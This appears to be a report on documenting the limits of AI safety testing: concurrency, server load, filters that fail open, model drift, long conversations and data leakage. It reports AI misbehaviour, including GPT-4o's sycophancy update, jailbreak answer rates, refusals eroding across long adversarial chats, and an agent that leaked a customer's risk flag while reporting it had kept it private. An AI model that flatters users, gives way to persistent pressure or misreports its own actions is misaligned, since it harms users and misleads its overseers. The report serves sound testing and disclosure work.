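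Lilienthal and Hong also examined 66 tasks in banking, travel and office work and judged that 56 were open to the fault. This count doesn't show how often the fault causes harm. Their three defences together reduced the share of runs containing the fault from 12% to 8%. That improvement is hard to interpret because they don't explain why so few runs contained the fault when 55 of the 66 original plans did.

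In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) scripted 16 kinds of operation on a real database, such as restarting a job or revoking someone's access, and had a second program change the data between the check and the write. Writes were unsafe in 45.5% of trials, whether or not the data was checked first. This rate reflects the experiment's design. Five of the eleven scripted conditions (45.5%) made the write unsafe, so both methods evidently failed every time they could. The rate would be much lower in ordinary use, because few changes would happen between the check and the write.

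With the safety conditions built into the write, none of the 3,520 trials ended in an unsafe write. But the conditions protected only against the hazards they covered. The researchers also tried five other hazards, and all five got through.

They also tested a blunter check, which blocks the write if the record's version number has changed since the agent read it. This was safe too, but it blocked the agent in 80% of the cases where the change was harmless. It was no longer fully safe when the language model, instead of the software around it, reported which version it had read. Some models gave the wrong number, and 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. A developer that reports "protected against double refunds" should therefore say which check it uses and what the check covers.

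Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced a related fault, the *lost update*, in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. In a lost update, two processes read the same record and each saves a changed copy, so the later save silently erases the earlier change. In trials with GPT-4o, agents acted on outdated data in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the kind of work. Khan designed the 1% and 100% cases to produce those results, so the figures don't measure how common the fault is. But because the rate varies so much with the work, a single failure rate means little without a description of that work. Khan adds that agent benchmarks don't test what happens when several processes change shared data at once, and that nobody can undo a payment or an email the way a database undoes a bad write.

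A web page can change after an agent has decided where to click, and an attacker can cause that change on purpose. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, found only two papers on such check-then-act faults. It reports that one of them showed the fault was exploitable in ten open-source browser agents. All of this research concerns wrong actions by agents that had no reason to refuse.

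### Answers that depend on how busy the server is

To save time, a server usually processes several users' requests together, as a *batch*. The size of the batch can change a model's answer even though no information passes between the requests.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains how other people's use of a server can change a model's answer. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of a sum can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The software that runs a language model adds numbers in whichever order is fastest for the current batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can determine which word the model outputs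 next when two are almost equally likely, and everything after that word may then differ too.

The company gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero, so the model always took the most likely word and should have given the same answer every time. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the engineers kept the order of the sums the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test on a smaller model, this change increased the time taken for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42.

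This experiment measured wording, and both wordings of Feynman's birthplace are acceptable. A developer also needs to know whether the same effect can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested this by giving models the same prompts under different batch conditions. On three small models, an automatic grader recorded a change in 0.51% of safety results and 0.14% of results on ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed answers and judged that 17 were real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were grading errors, such as a refusal in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, or less than one changed answer per 500 prompts.

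An extension to 15 models found rates from 0% to 2.39%. The top of that range may be too high, because it came from automatic grading and nobody checked the answers by hand. More changes went from answering to refusing (159) than from refusing to answering (81). Batching therefore made these models slightly less predictable without making them less safe overall.

Kadadekar also varied the content of the other requests in the batch and found no overall effect. The experiment could only detect differences of 4.7 percentage points or more, and server records confirmed that requests had shared a batch in just 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 answers that switched between safe and unsafe, 28 became unsafe, so a small effect remains possible.

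The cause is better established. Of 55 results that had changed before, 22 changed again on the standard software, and none changed when the software kept the order of its sums fixed. Most of the models were small, and one person did the hand review, so the rates may not apply to the largest commercial models. Kadadekar recommends running refusal tests at the batch setting that users will get.

*Safety in Batches* (2026) uses "batch" in another sense, to mean several questions in a single prompt. The model's internal signal for refusing weakened as the number of questions grew, so a harmful question among many harmless ones may be more likely to get an answer. Because the two senses could confuse a reviewer, a document that mentions "batch testing" should specify which it means.

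### What a system does when it falls behind

Suppose the refund chatbot can answer 20 requests a second and 25 arrive. The queue grows by five every second. After 40 seconds, 200 requests are waiting, and a new customer waits 10 seconds for an answer. If the shop's website has a 10-second limit, later requests start to time out. At a steady 15 requests a second no queue would form, so a test at that rate would not reveal the problem.

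OpenAI described a ChatGPT outage involving this kind of threshold. Engineers had moved the service to a new group of cache servers with the wrong connection limit. They had tried the new servers in a test environment, in a small trial release and alongside the live system, but none of these tests reached the limit. The outage made ChatGPT unavailable, which is a different problem from making it unsafe.

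A timeout can also cause harm directly. The chatbot's payment request may go through while the confirmation arrives too late. If the chatbot retries as if the payment had failed, the customer gets two refunds, this time from a single agent. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) identifies such retries as a source of duplicate actions and proposes that agents check whether an action took effect before repeating it. Retries also add requests to a system that is already responding slowly.

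A busy service might send some requests to a different model, often a smaller one, or to servers with different settings. Results for the tested model then don't apply to those requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* shows how hard such a switch can be to notice, though this one was accidental. In August 2025 a fault sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of users of the coding agent Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

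At the original 0.8%, a tester who sent 100 requests would have expected fewer than one to go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages also tended to return to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. Another of the three faults appeared only at certain batch sizes and could make the model skip its most likely next word.

Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the live system. It also said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and attributed the problems entirely to bugs. The postmortem covers answer quality and does not report whether refusals changed.

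A system short of memory or time may also drop part of a long conversation. If the missing part contained the instruction "ask a clerk before refunding more than $50", the chatbot continues without it. InfoQ (2026) reported a similar fault in Claude Code, a caching bug related to removing old context from idle sessions. Inactivity, rather than heavy load, triggered the removal, and the complaints were again about quality. The incident shows that a system can lose context for reasons a short test conversation would never trigger.

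### When the safety filter doesn't answer in time

Many products use a separate filter to check each request or answer for harmful content. The filter has its own capacity, so it can time out while the model is still working. The product must then either block the request (*failing closed*) or let it through unchecked (*failing open*).

According to Microsoft's guide to content filtering for Azure AI models, as of November 2025, if the filter is down or too slow, "your request will still complete without content filtering". The response still carries a success code. Only an error message in one of its fields shows that the filter did not run, so a customer whose software doesn't check for that message would not know.

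Other products have different defaults. TrueFoundry sells a gateway that passes requests between applications and models, and Fiddler sells such a filter, also called a *guardrail*.

| Product | What goes wrong | Default response |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft content filter | The filter is down or too slow | Lets the request through |
| TrueFoundry gateway | A guardrail times out or returns an error | Lets the request through |
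| Fiddler guardrail | The application cannot reach the guardrail | Blocks the request |
| Fiddler guardrail | A check inside the guardrail times out or fails | Lets the request through |

The two entries for Fiddler show why the claim that "the guardrail fails closed" may be only partly true. Customers can change both settings, so a reviewer needs to know the developer's choices as well as the defaults.

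TrueFoundry fails open by default so that an application stays available when a guardrail provider has problems. That is probably the better choice for a service that answers questions about opening hours. But the refund chatbot moves money, and the shop could more easily tolerate ten minutes without automatic refunds than refunds issued without the guardrail.

Even short failures can matter. If a filter misses a share *m* of harmful requests when it runs, and fails open on a share *u* of all requests, the share that gets past it is

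*u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*.

With *m* at 1% and *u* at 3%, the result is about 4%, four times the rate that testing the filter alone would show. The formula assumes that harmful requests are no more common during failures than at other times. An attacker who learned to overload the filter could make that assumption false.

Some products are designed to show text before the filter has checked it. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an earlier version of the guide, described an optional mode for approved customers in which each word appeared immediately and the filter checked it afterwards. The warning could arrive up to about 1,000 characters after the harmful text. A test that graded only whether the filter eventually flagged an answer would not record what the user had already read.

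These guides describe what the products are designed to do but don't report how often the filters time out. Published measurements of safety under concurrency or load are scarce. Kadadekar knew of no earlier work that had directly tested batching as a cause of safety failures, and Kadadekar's own study varied the batch size without overloading the system. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reviews methods for evaluating AI safety, and none of the headings in its table of contents mentions concurrency or load. This is weak evidence of a gap, since a review can discuss a subject without giving it a heading. Developers who haven't tested these conditions themselves therefore have little outside evidence to use.

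### What to put in the entry

An entry on concurrency and load should give the number of simultaneous users and agents, the request rate, the batch settings, and what the system does when a safeguard is unavailable. For the refund chatbot it might read:

> We ran the chatbot for two hours with 50 simulated customers at once, each served by a separate agent. Together they sent five requests a second, about half the rate of our busiest hour last year. One request in twenty ended early, and no reply contained another customer's data. Every customer had a different order, and we have not tested two agents working on the same order. We ran our refusal tests one request at a time. Our model provider sets the batch size and has not told us what it is. If the safety filter does not answer within two seconds, the chatbot stops and passes the customer to a clerk. We tested this by switching the filter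 off, but not by overloading it.

A reviewer needs both the number of users and the request rate, because neither can be worked out from the other. Fifty people who each write once a minute send less than one request a second, while a single program can send hundreds a second. The reviewer can then compare the tested rate with the rate in the busiest hour and see that the results cover only half the load the chatbot has already faced.

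The sentence about different orders shows that the test could not have caught two agents refunding the same order, which could lose the shop money. Without that sentence, a reviewer might assume that testing with 50 simultaneous customers had covered this risk. The statement about batch size is useful even though the shop doesn't know the answer, because a reviewer can ask the provider.

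## How long does a test result stay valid?

Suppose the shop ran all its tests on the refund chatbot in March, and customers are still using it in September. Whether the results still apply depends on what has changed since March. Model drift has four sources, and each makes different results out of date.

| What changed | Example | Results that lapse | Results that may still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
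| The model | The provider releases an update. | Anything that depends on the model's answers, including error rates and refusals | Tests of the shop's own software, such as the database check against double refunds |
| The prompts, tools or filters around the model | The shop adds "keep answers short" to the chatbot's instructions. | Tests of the whole chatbot | The provider's tests of the model alone |
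| The users or their messages | More customers ask about damaged goods, or attackers learn a new trick. | The overall error rate, and claims to resist attacks | The error rate for each type of request |
| The facts | The shop cuts the refund deadline from 30 days to 14. | Tests whose correct answer has changed | Tests of privacy and refusals |

Changes in users or facts can make a result lapse even if nobody touches the chatbot.

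### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of drift, compared two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released three months apart. Each version had to classify 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, as prime or composite (not prime). GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The later, June version of GPT-4 called almost every number composite, so it was right about half the time. It also no longer followed the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four.

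An early version of the paper tested only prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that it had measured a change in behaviour, which many readers mistook for lost capability. A model's capability is what it can do, while its behaviour is what it does given a particular prompt. Providers often adjust behaviour with further training, which leaves capability largely intact. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had mostly guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so they thought neither version could tell whether a number was prime.

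Chen and colleagues' revised test included composites, and the March version still scored 84.0%. The choice of numbers probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with small factors, but Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. More than half of those composites are even, and the March version could recognise an even number as composite.

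The coding results support the critics more clearly. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10% because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70% of the June programs worked, up from 52% for the earlier version. The model had become better at writing code, but if a company fed its answers straight into other software, the company's product would have broken. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that behaviour drift can cause this kind of damage.

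The distinction matters less for safety results, because a refusal is itself a behaviour. Chen and colleagues also asked 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer, first directly and then inside a well-known jailbreak.

| Share of questions answered directly | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain question | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 2% | 8% |
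| GPT-3.5, jailbreak | 100% | 96% |

A reviewer relying on the March figures in June would have thought GPT-4 less safe than it was. GPT-3.5 did worse in June on plain questions, but only by six questions, which may be chance. An old result can therefore make a model look more or less safe than it is.

### An update that passed its release tests

A retest helps only if it covers the behaviour that changed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that reached all ChatGPT users on April 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the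 main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. That trial was a poor check for sycophancy, since people may well give high ratings to a chatbot that flatters them. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, began withdrawing it three days later, and described the release as "the wrong call". Staff had already discussed sycophancy as a risk, but no release test measured it, so OpenAI could have listed it as an untested behaviour.

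In under a week, the name GPT-4o referred to three configurations: the older model, the update, and the update with corrective instructions that OpenAI added. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that researchers who had evaluated GPT-4o days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to explain known limitations even for small updates. That promise would not have covered sycophancy in April, because OpenAI didn't yet know that the update had this weakness. A list of behaviours that had no release test could have included sycophancy.

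### The product can change while the model stays the same

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. One was the caching bug described earlier. Another, made on March 4, lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. The third, on April 16, added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more.

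Anthropic had tested the new instruction for several weeks and found no decline. It later ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them, and removed the instruction on April 20. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) saw no change, so an auditor who tested only through the API would have missed the decline in Claude Code. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt (its standing instructions). The complaints and tests concerned quality, not safety.

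Some changes happen without proper approval. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot. A plan to retest after each approved change would have missed changes made by an employee acting alone.

### When users or facts change

After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. When the mix of uses shifts like this, a test result averaged over the old mix no longer describes the product.

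Suppose the refund chatbot makes errors on 2% of ordinary requests and 10% of requests about damaged goods. If damaged goods make up 5% of requests, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%. If a careless delivery firm raises that share to 40%, the rate becomes 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%. The overall error rate has more than doubled, although the chatbot handles each type of request as before. If the developer publishes the two rates separately, a reviewer can recalculate the overall rate for the current mix of requests. This works only for types of request that the developer tested.

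A test result can become outdated when a change in the facts changes the correct answer. If a shop cuts its refund deadline to 14 days, a chatbot that still approves a refund on day 20 is wrong, even though the same reply passed a test in March. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) includes the freshness of a system's knowledge among the limitations that buyers need to know, so that they can have a person check answers on fast-changing topics.

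### Detecting a changed model behind an unchanged name

A shop that buys its model from a provider may not hear about an update. A security report on ordinary software can name a version whose files never change, but Ristea and Mavroudis explain that the name of an online AI model refers to whatever combination of model, instructions, filters and server software the provider is running at that moment. They call a safety claim *bound* if the name refers to the tested configuration for every user, place and time the claim is meant to cover. An unbound claim may still be true, but nobody can reliably tell which system it describes.

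OpenAI returns a "fingerprint" code that is meant to help customers notice changes. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed 69,600 observations of this code across six model names over two months. None of the names was stable enough to tie a claim to, not even those that include a fixed date. This finding is about whether a name keeps referring to the same system, and a new code doesn't show that the model became any less safe.

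Outsiders can also look for changes in the answers themselves. Chauvin and colleagues use prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's next output. If the model's scores for the two tokens differ by *d*, it chooses the higher-scoring one with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*)),

where *T* is the temperature setting. When the scores are equal, each token appears half the time. Now suppose an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share becomes 50.25%, and a tester would need a huge number of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes 99.995%, which a handful of samples would reveal.

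One way to check whether a model has changed is to send it the same prompts at different times and compare the results. To find suitable prompts, researchers sent random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those whose output tokens varied. They tried this on 131 online model services from 34 providers and found suitable prompts for most of them. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that also rely only on a model's output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method sensitive enough to detect a single step of further training. However, it needs token probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, supplied them.

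These methods can signal that a model may have changed, but the shop still has to rerun its safety tests to learn what changed. A change of hardware can trigger a signal without affecting safety, and a provider that knew the test prompts could avoid triggering one by tuning a new model to give the old answers.

### Change within one conversation

A chatbot's behaviour can also change within an hour, even if the model and everything around it stay the same. Earlier messages remain in the text the model reads, so its fiftieth reply is based on very different input from its first.

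In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one copy of a model play a user who kept pursuing a harmful request, while another copy replied. They used three open-weight models and two opening requests, one for medical advice that should come from a professional and one for dangerous information about building weapons. A separate model, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

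For short conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message, so that each run branched into 2,048 conversations. They did ten runs for each model and request. Branching soon takes too much computation, so for long conversations they generated 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and request, up to the 51st reply.

| Model and request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
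|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the fall came within the first six replies, so extending a one-message test by a few replies would have revealed it. The exact percentages are less certain. They are statistically precise because they come from thousands of conversations, but they cover only two requests, and no person checked the labels. They also include conversations in which the model had already given an unsafe reply, so they don't show how often a model that has refused 50 times complies on the next attempt.

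The cause is also unclear. The simulated user never gave up, so the study can't separate the effect of persistence from that of length. Later in the conversations, Llama Guard rated more of the user's messages as safe while the replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the accumulated history matters, though a user can still pursue a harmful goal through messages that look innocent.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges a similar weakness in ChatGPT, that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI disclosed this limitation without giving a failure rate or the conversation length at which the problem begins.

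OpenAI later said that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Without the starting rates, a reader cannot tell how often the responses are now safe, since a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

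OpenAI also tested cases in which signs of danger were spread over several conversations. ChatGPT now uses short safety notes to connect these signs. If a product carries information between conversations, testing it only on single conversations, however long, misses such cases.

### What monitoring can and cannot replace

Monitoring a system in use can reveal drift between tests. It can also expose behaviour that the tests missed. In 2026 OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour in an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on that behaviour, and then restored access.

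In March 2026, the US standards agency NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) as report AI 800-4. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 200 experts. It divides monitoring into six kinds, which check a system's functions, infrastructure, interaction with people, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society.

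Several of the gaps they report concern how long a test result stays valid. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had measured a baseline before release, since without one a later measurement cannot show drift. They also wanted thresholds for deciding when a deviation requires action. In live use, monitors often lack correct answers to compare against. The shop's testers knew which refunds to approve, but for real requests somebody has to work that out case by case.

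Thresholds for retesting are hard to set. Suppose a clerk checks 100 refund decisions a week and the true error rate stays at 2%. The clerk will still find four or more errors in about one week in seven, by chance. If the shop retests whenever the count reaches four, it will often retest when the error rate hasn't changed. If it waits for a much higher count, it may miss a doubling of the error rate for weeks.

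Participants also did not agree on how often to monitor or what should trigger a new evaluation. The NIST report records expert opinion and sets no interval. A developer that promises "regular monitoring" is therefore not committing to any shared standard, so a reviewer needs to know the developer's schedule.

### Documents that change with the system

A developer can revise its safety document as it learns more. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a "Hazard-Aware System Card", which includes a running record of a system's security and safety. Each fixed safety flaw would get an identification number, like the CVE numbers that security engineers use for publicly disclosed software flaws. A buyer could then check whether the developer had fixed a particular flaw.

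The numbers would cover only flaws that somebody has found, so an untested behaviour would not receive one. They would also be less useful for online models than for ordinary software. A CVE record can list the affected versions because those versions never change, but Ristea and Mavroudis found that the model names they studied were not stable in this way.

Frequent updates can also mislead readers. If a developer adds one new result in September and changes the date at the top of the card, results from March look just as recent. Dating every result separately avoids this. Keeping old versions of the card available lets a reviewer see whether the developer fixed a limitation or only deleted the line describing it.

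### What to put in the entry

An entry on how current a result is should give the exact version, the test date, the longest conversation tested and the events that trigger a retest. For the refund chatbot it might read:

> We ran these tests from March 3 to 7, 2026, on the provider's model dated January 12, with version 14 of our instructions and a 30-day refund deadline. On May 2 we moved to version 15 of the instructions. Since then we have repeated the tests of the $50 limit but not the hostile-input tests. Our longest test conversation had 12 chatbot replies, and the longest real one last month had 85. The chatbot keeps no memory between conversations. We rerun the full set when we change the instructions, tools or filter, when our weekly check suggests that the model has changed, when the refund policy changes, when more than 20% of requests concern damaged goods, or after six months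 at the latest.

A reviewer can use the version details to compare the tested chatbot with the current one. Here, the comparison shows that nobody has tested the current instructions with hostile input, even though the shop's own rule requires a full retest.

The entry counts the model's replies because "turns" is ambiguous. Salmani and Lewis count messages from both sides as turns, so their longest conversations had 101 turns but only 51 replies from the model. The comparison with the longest real conversation matters as much as the unit because it shows that some customers have far longer conversations than any the shop tested.

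Each trigger in the entry responds to one of the four sources of drift, except the six-month limit, which covers changes nobody noticed. The 20% threshold is a judgement, and another shop might choose a different figure. Because the shop publishes its threshold, a reviewer can ask for the current share of damaged goods and check whether a retest is due.

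## How should a developer choose and word the list?

Nobody can list every untested condition, partly because conditions combine. The refund chatbot's customer may be hostile and may write in Spanish. Two agents may be working on the same order, the server may be busy, and the conversation may be long. These five yes/no conditions give 32 combinations, and a sixth would double that to 64.

### Covering pairs of conditions

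Software testers reduce the work with *combinatorial testing*. They choose a small set of tests in which every combination of any two conditions appears at least once. Ministry of Testing's *Software testers unite*, an article on a site for professional testers, gives a set of six that does this for any five yes/no conditions. Here it is with the chatbot's conditions filled in:

| Test | Hostile customer | Spanish | Two agents on one order | Busy server | Long conversation |
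|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | either | yes | no | no | no |
| 6 | either | no | yes | yes | yes |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, but combinations of three conditions can still be missing. For example, no test has a hostile customer writing in Spanish while the server is busy. Covering every combination of three takes 11 tests.

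The method works well if most failures need only one or two conditions. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010) reports that a single condition triggered 67% of failures in one NASA database system, and one or two conditions triggered 93%. It also warns that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% or more of a system's bugs.

Those figures come from conventional software, which usually gives the same result for the same input. A chatbot that fails 2% of the time on some combination will probably pass a single trial, so each row of the table needs many trials. *TestifAI* (2026), which presents a testing method for neural networks, points out that combinatorial testing assumes most failures involve few factors. A developer would have to check that assumption for a chatbot.

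"We covered every pair" also means little without the list of conditions. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, shows that the guarantee depends on how testers divide up the conditions. The chatbot's table treats language as "Spanish or not", so six perfect results would not show how well the chatbot works in Tagalog.

### A rule for what to list

Combinatorial testing helps only with conditions the developer has already chosen. To choose what to disclose, a developer can list an untested condition when all of the following are true:

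- Users will plausibly meet it.
- A failure there could do harm.
- Existing results do not carry over to it.

The shop's list should include reading photographs of damaged goods. Customers will send them, a misread photograph could lead to a wrong refund, and tests on text don't show how well the chatbot reads pictures. The list can leave out writing poems about parcels, because a bad poem harms nobody. It can also leave out use on phones if phones and laptops send identical text to the same software, because a laptop test then covers both.

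A developer has less reason to leave out a rare condition when attackers are involved, because they look for conditions that nobody tested. A shop with a chatbot that delivers only in the United States and Mexico could leave Icelandic off the list if all its customers were honest, but a thief could use Icelandic to get past a filter tested only in English. If the chatbot answers in Icelandic, the shop should list the language as untested.

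The hardest judgement is whether test results carry over to an untested condition, because intuition is unreliable here. A model that refuses a request in English may comply with it in Yoruba, which many people would not have expected. A developer should list an untested condition unless it can explain why its existing results apply there.

Developers who rely on public benchmarks will have the same gaps in their own testing. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 81% tested only known risks with predetermined triggers, 68% used single exchanges rather than conversations, and only 34% specified which risks they left out. They recommend that every benchmark name the types of risk it covers and excludes, and its assumptions about how people will use the system. Until that is common, developers have to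 read the test questions to find the gaps.

### Conditions beyond the familiar five

A developer can start the list with hostile input, other languages, concurrency, load and drift. The table gives other conditions that often meet the rule, with examples from the shop.

| Condition | Why the shop's results might not carry over |
|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | The shop tested a chatbot that could only look up orders, then allowed it to issue refunds and change delivery addresses. |
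| Several agents together | The refund agent passed its tests alone. It now acts on messages from a stock agent, including mistaken ones. |
| A different configuration | The provider tested the model with a safety filter that the shop does not use. |
| User groups | Every tester was an adult, but children use their parents' accounts. |
| Images and audio | The shop tested typed messages, and customers can now send photographs. |
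| Fine-tuned copies | If the shop trained its own copy of the model on past chats, the extra training could weaken the copy's refusals. |
| Detection of tests | Every test order has a number beginning with "TEST", so the model could treat real orders differently. |

### Leaks in ordinary use

Much safety testing concentrates on attackers, but in June 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea published evidence that ordinary requests need as much attention. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues gave agents 12 routine office and customer-service tasks, such as welcoming new employees and tracking deliveries. The files the agents needed also contained passwords, health details or internal notes, and the researchers checked whether the agents passed these on to the wrong people.

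Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times with each of three unnamed models, for a total of 720 runs. Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs met every criterion for correctness and safety, depending on the model, the institute and the set of tasks.

An agent could do its job well and still handle data unsafely. In one task, a customer asked about a late laptop and pressed for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to share. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models did everything the task required every time, but none of their runs was fully safe. The third model was slightly less accurate and leaked nothing.

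Another task closely resembles the refund chatbot's work. A customer wanted a refund for a faulty headset, and the shop's records marked the customer as a risk. In one run, the agent noted that it must not reveal this. It then sent the customer a message listing a "critical" risk level and a "flagged" watchlist status, and reported that it had kept this information private.

The researchers also did not count inaction as safety. If an agent never sent an email, they marked the question of whether the email leaked anything as "NA" and left it out of the safety score. In one set of tasks, they marked 19.1% of the safety criteria "NA" for one model. A developer's document should call such cases "not tested", because "not applicable" would suggest that the risk cannot arise.

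The two environments sometimes gave quite different results. On the same six tasks, one model was fully correct and safe in 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 35.0% of Korea's. A buyer whose software differs from the developer's could see a similar gap, which is a reason to list changed configurations as untested.

Twelve tasks can't show how often agents leak data in general, and the customer in the laptop case was instructed to be pushy. A single model played the users and graded the runs, though people who checked a sample agreed with 99.3% of its judgements in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. But the study shows that agents can leak sensitive data when nobody is attacking them, so the chatbot could pass a hostile-input test and still reveal internal notes to ordinary customers.

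### What zero failures prove

Suppose the shop tests a condition and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the chatbot resists hidden instructions in all 300 test files, the shop can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate for such files is below about 1%. With no trials, (1 − *p*)⁰ equals 1 whatever *p* is, so the shop cannot rule out any failure rate, even 100%.

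| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on methods for evaluating AI, words such a result well. Its evaluator raised no false alarms in 20 trials. The paper reports the 13.9% bound, states that the result does not mean the evaluator has no false positives, and offers no guarantee for untested kinds of component.

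Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same mathematics to argue that clean results are more useful than some critics suggest, provided the harm isn't too rare. If a model fails 1% of the time, 299 independent prompts have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. If it fails once in 1,000 prompts, a test of 520 prompts has a 59.4% chance of exposing none. To bound the failure rate at one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 clean trials.

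The bound also depends on the trials being independent. Suppose the shop made its 300 files by rewording three templates. If the chatbot treats every version of a template the same way, the shop has really run three trials, and the upper bound is 63%. Most cases are less extreme. Kaur gives a common correction, which divides the number of trials by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* measures how alike their results are. With families of ten and a *ρ* of 0.1, 300 files are worth about 158, and the bound roughly doubles to 1.9%. Kaur recommends this only as a rough guide. An attacker who revises each attempt after seeing the last reply is running one long trial, so 100 linked attempts don't count as 100.

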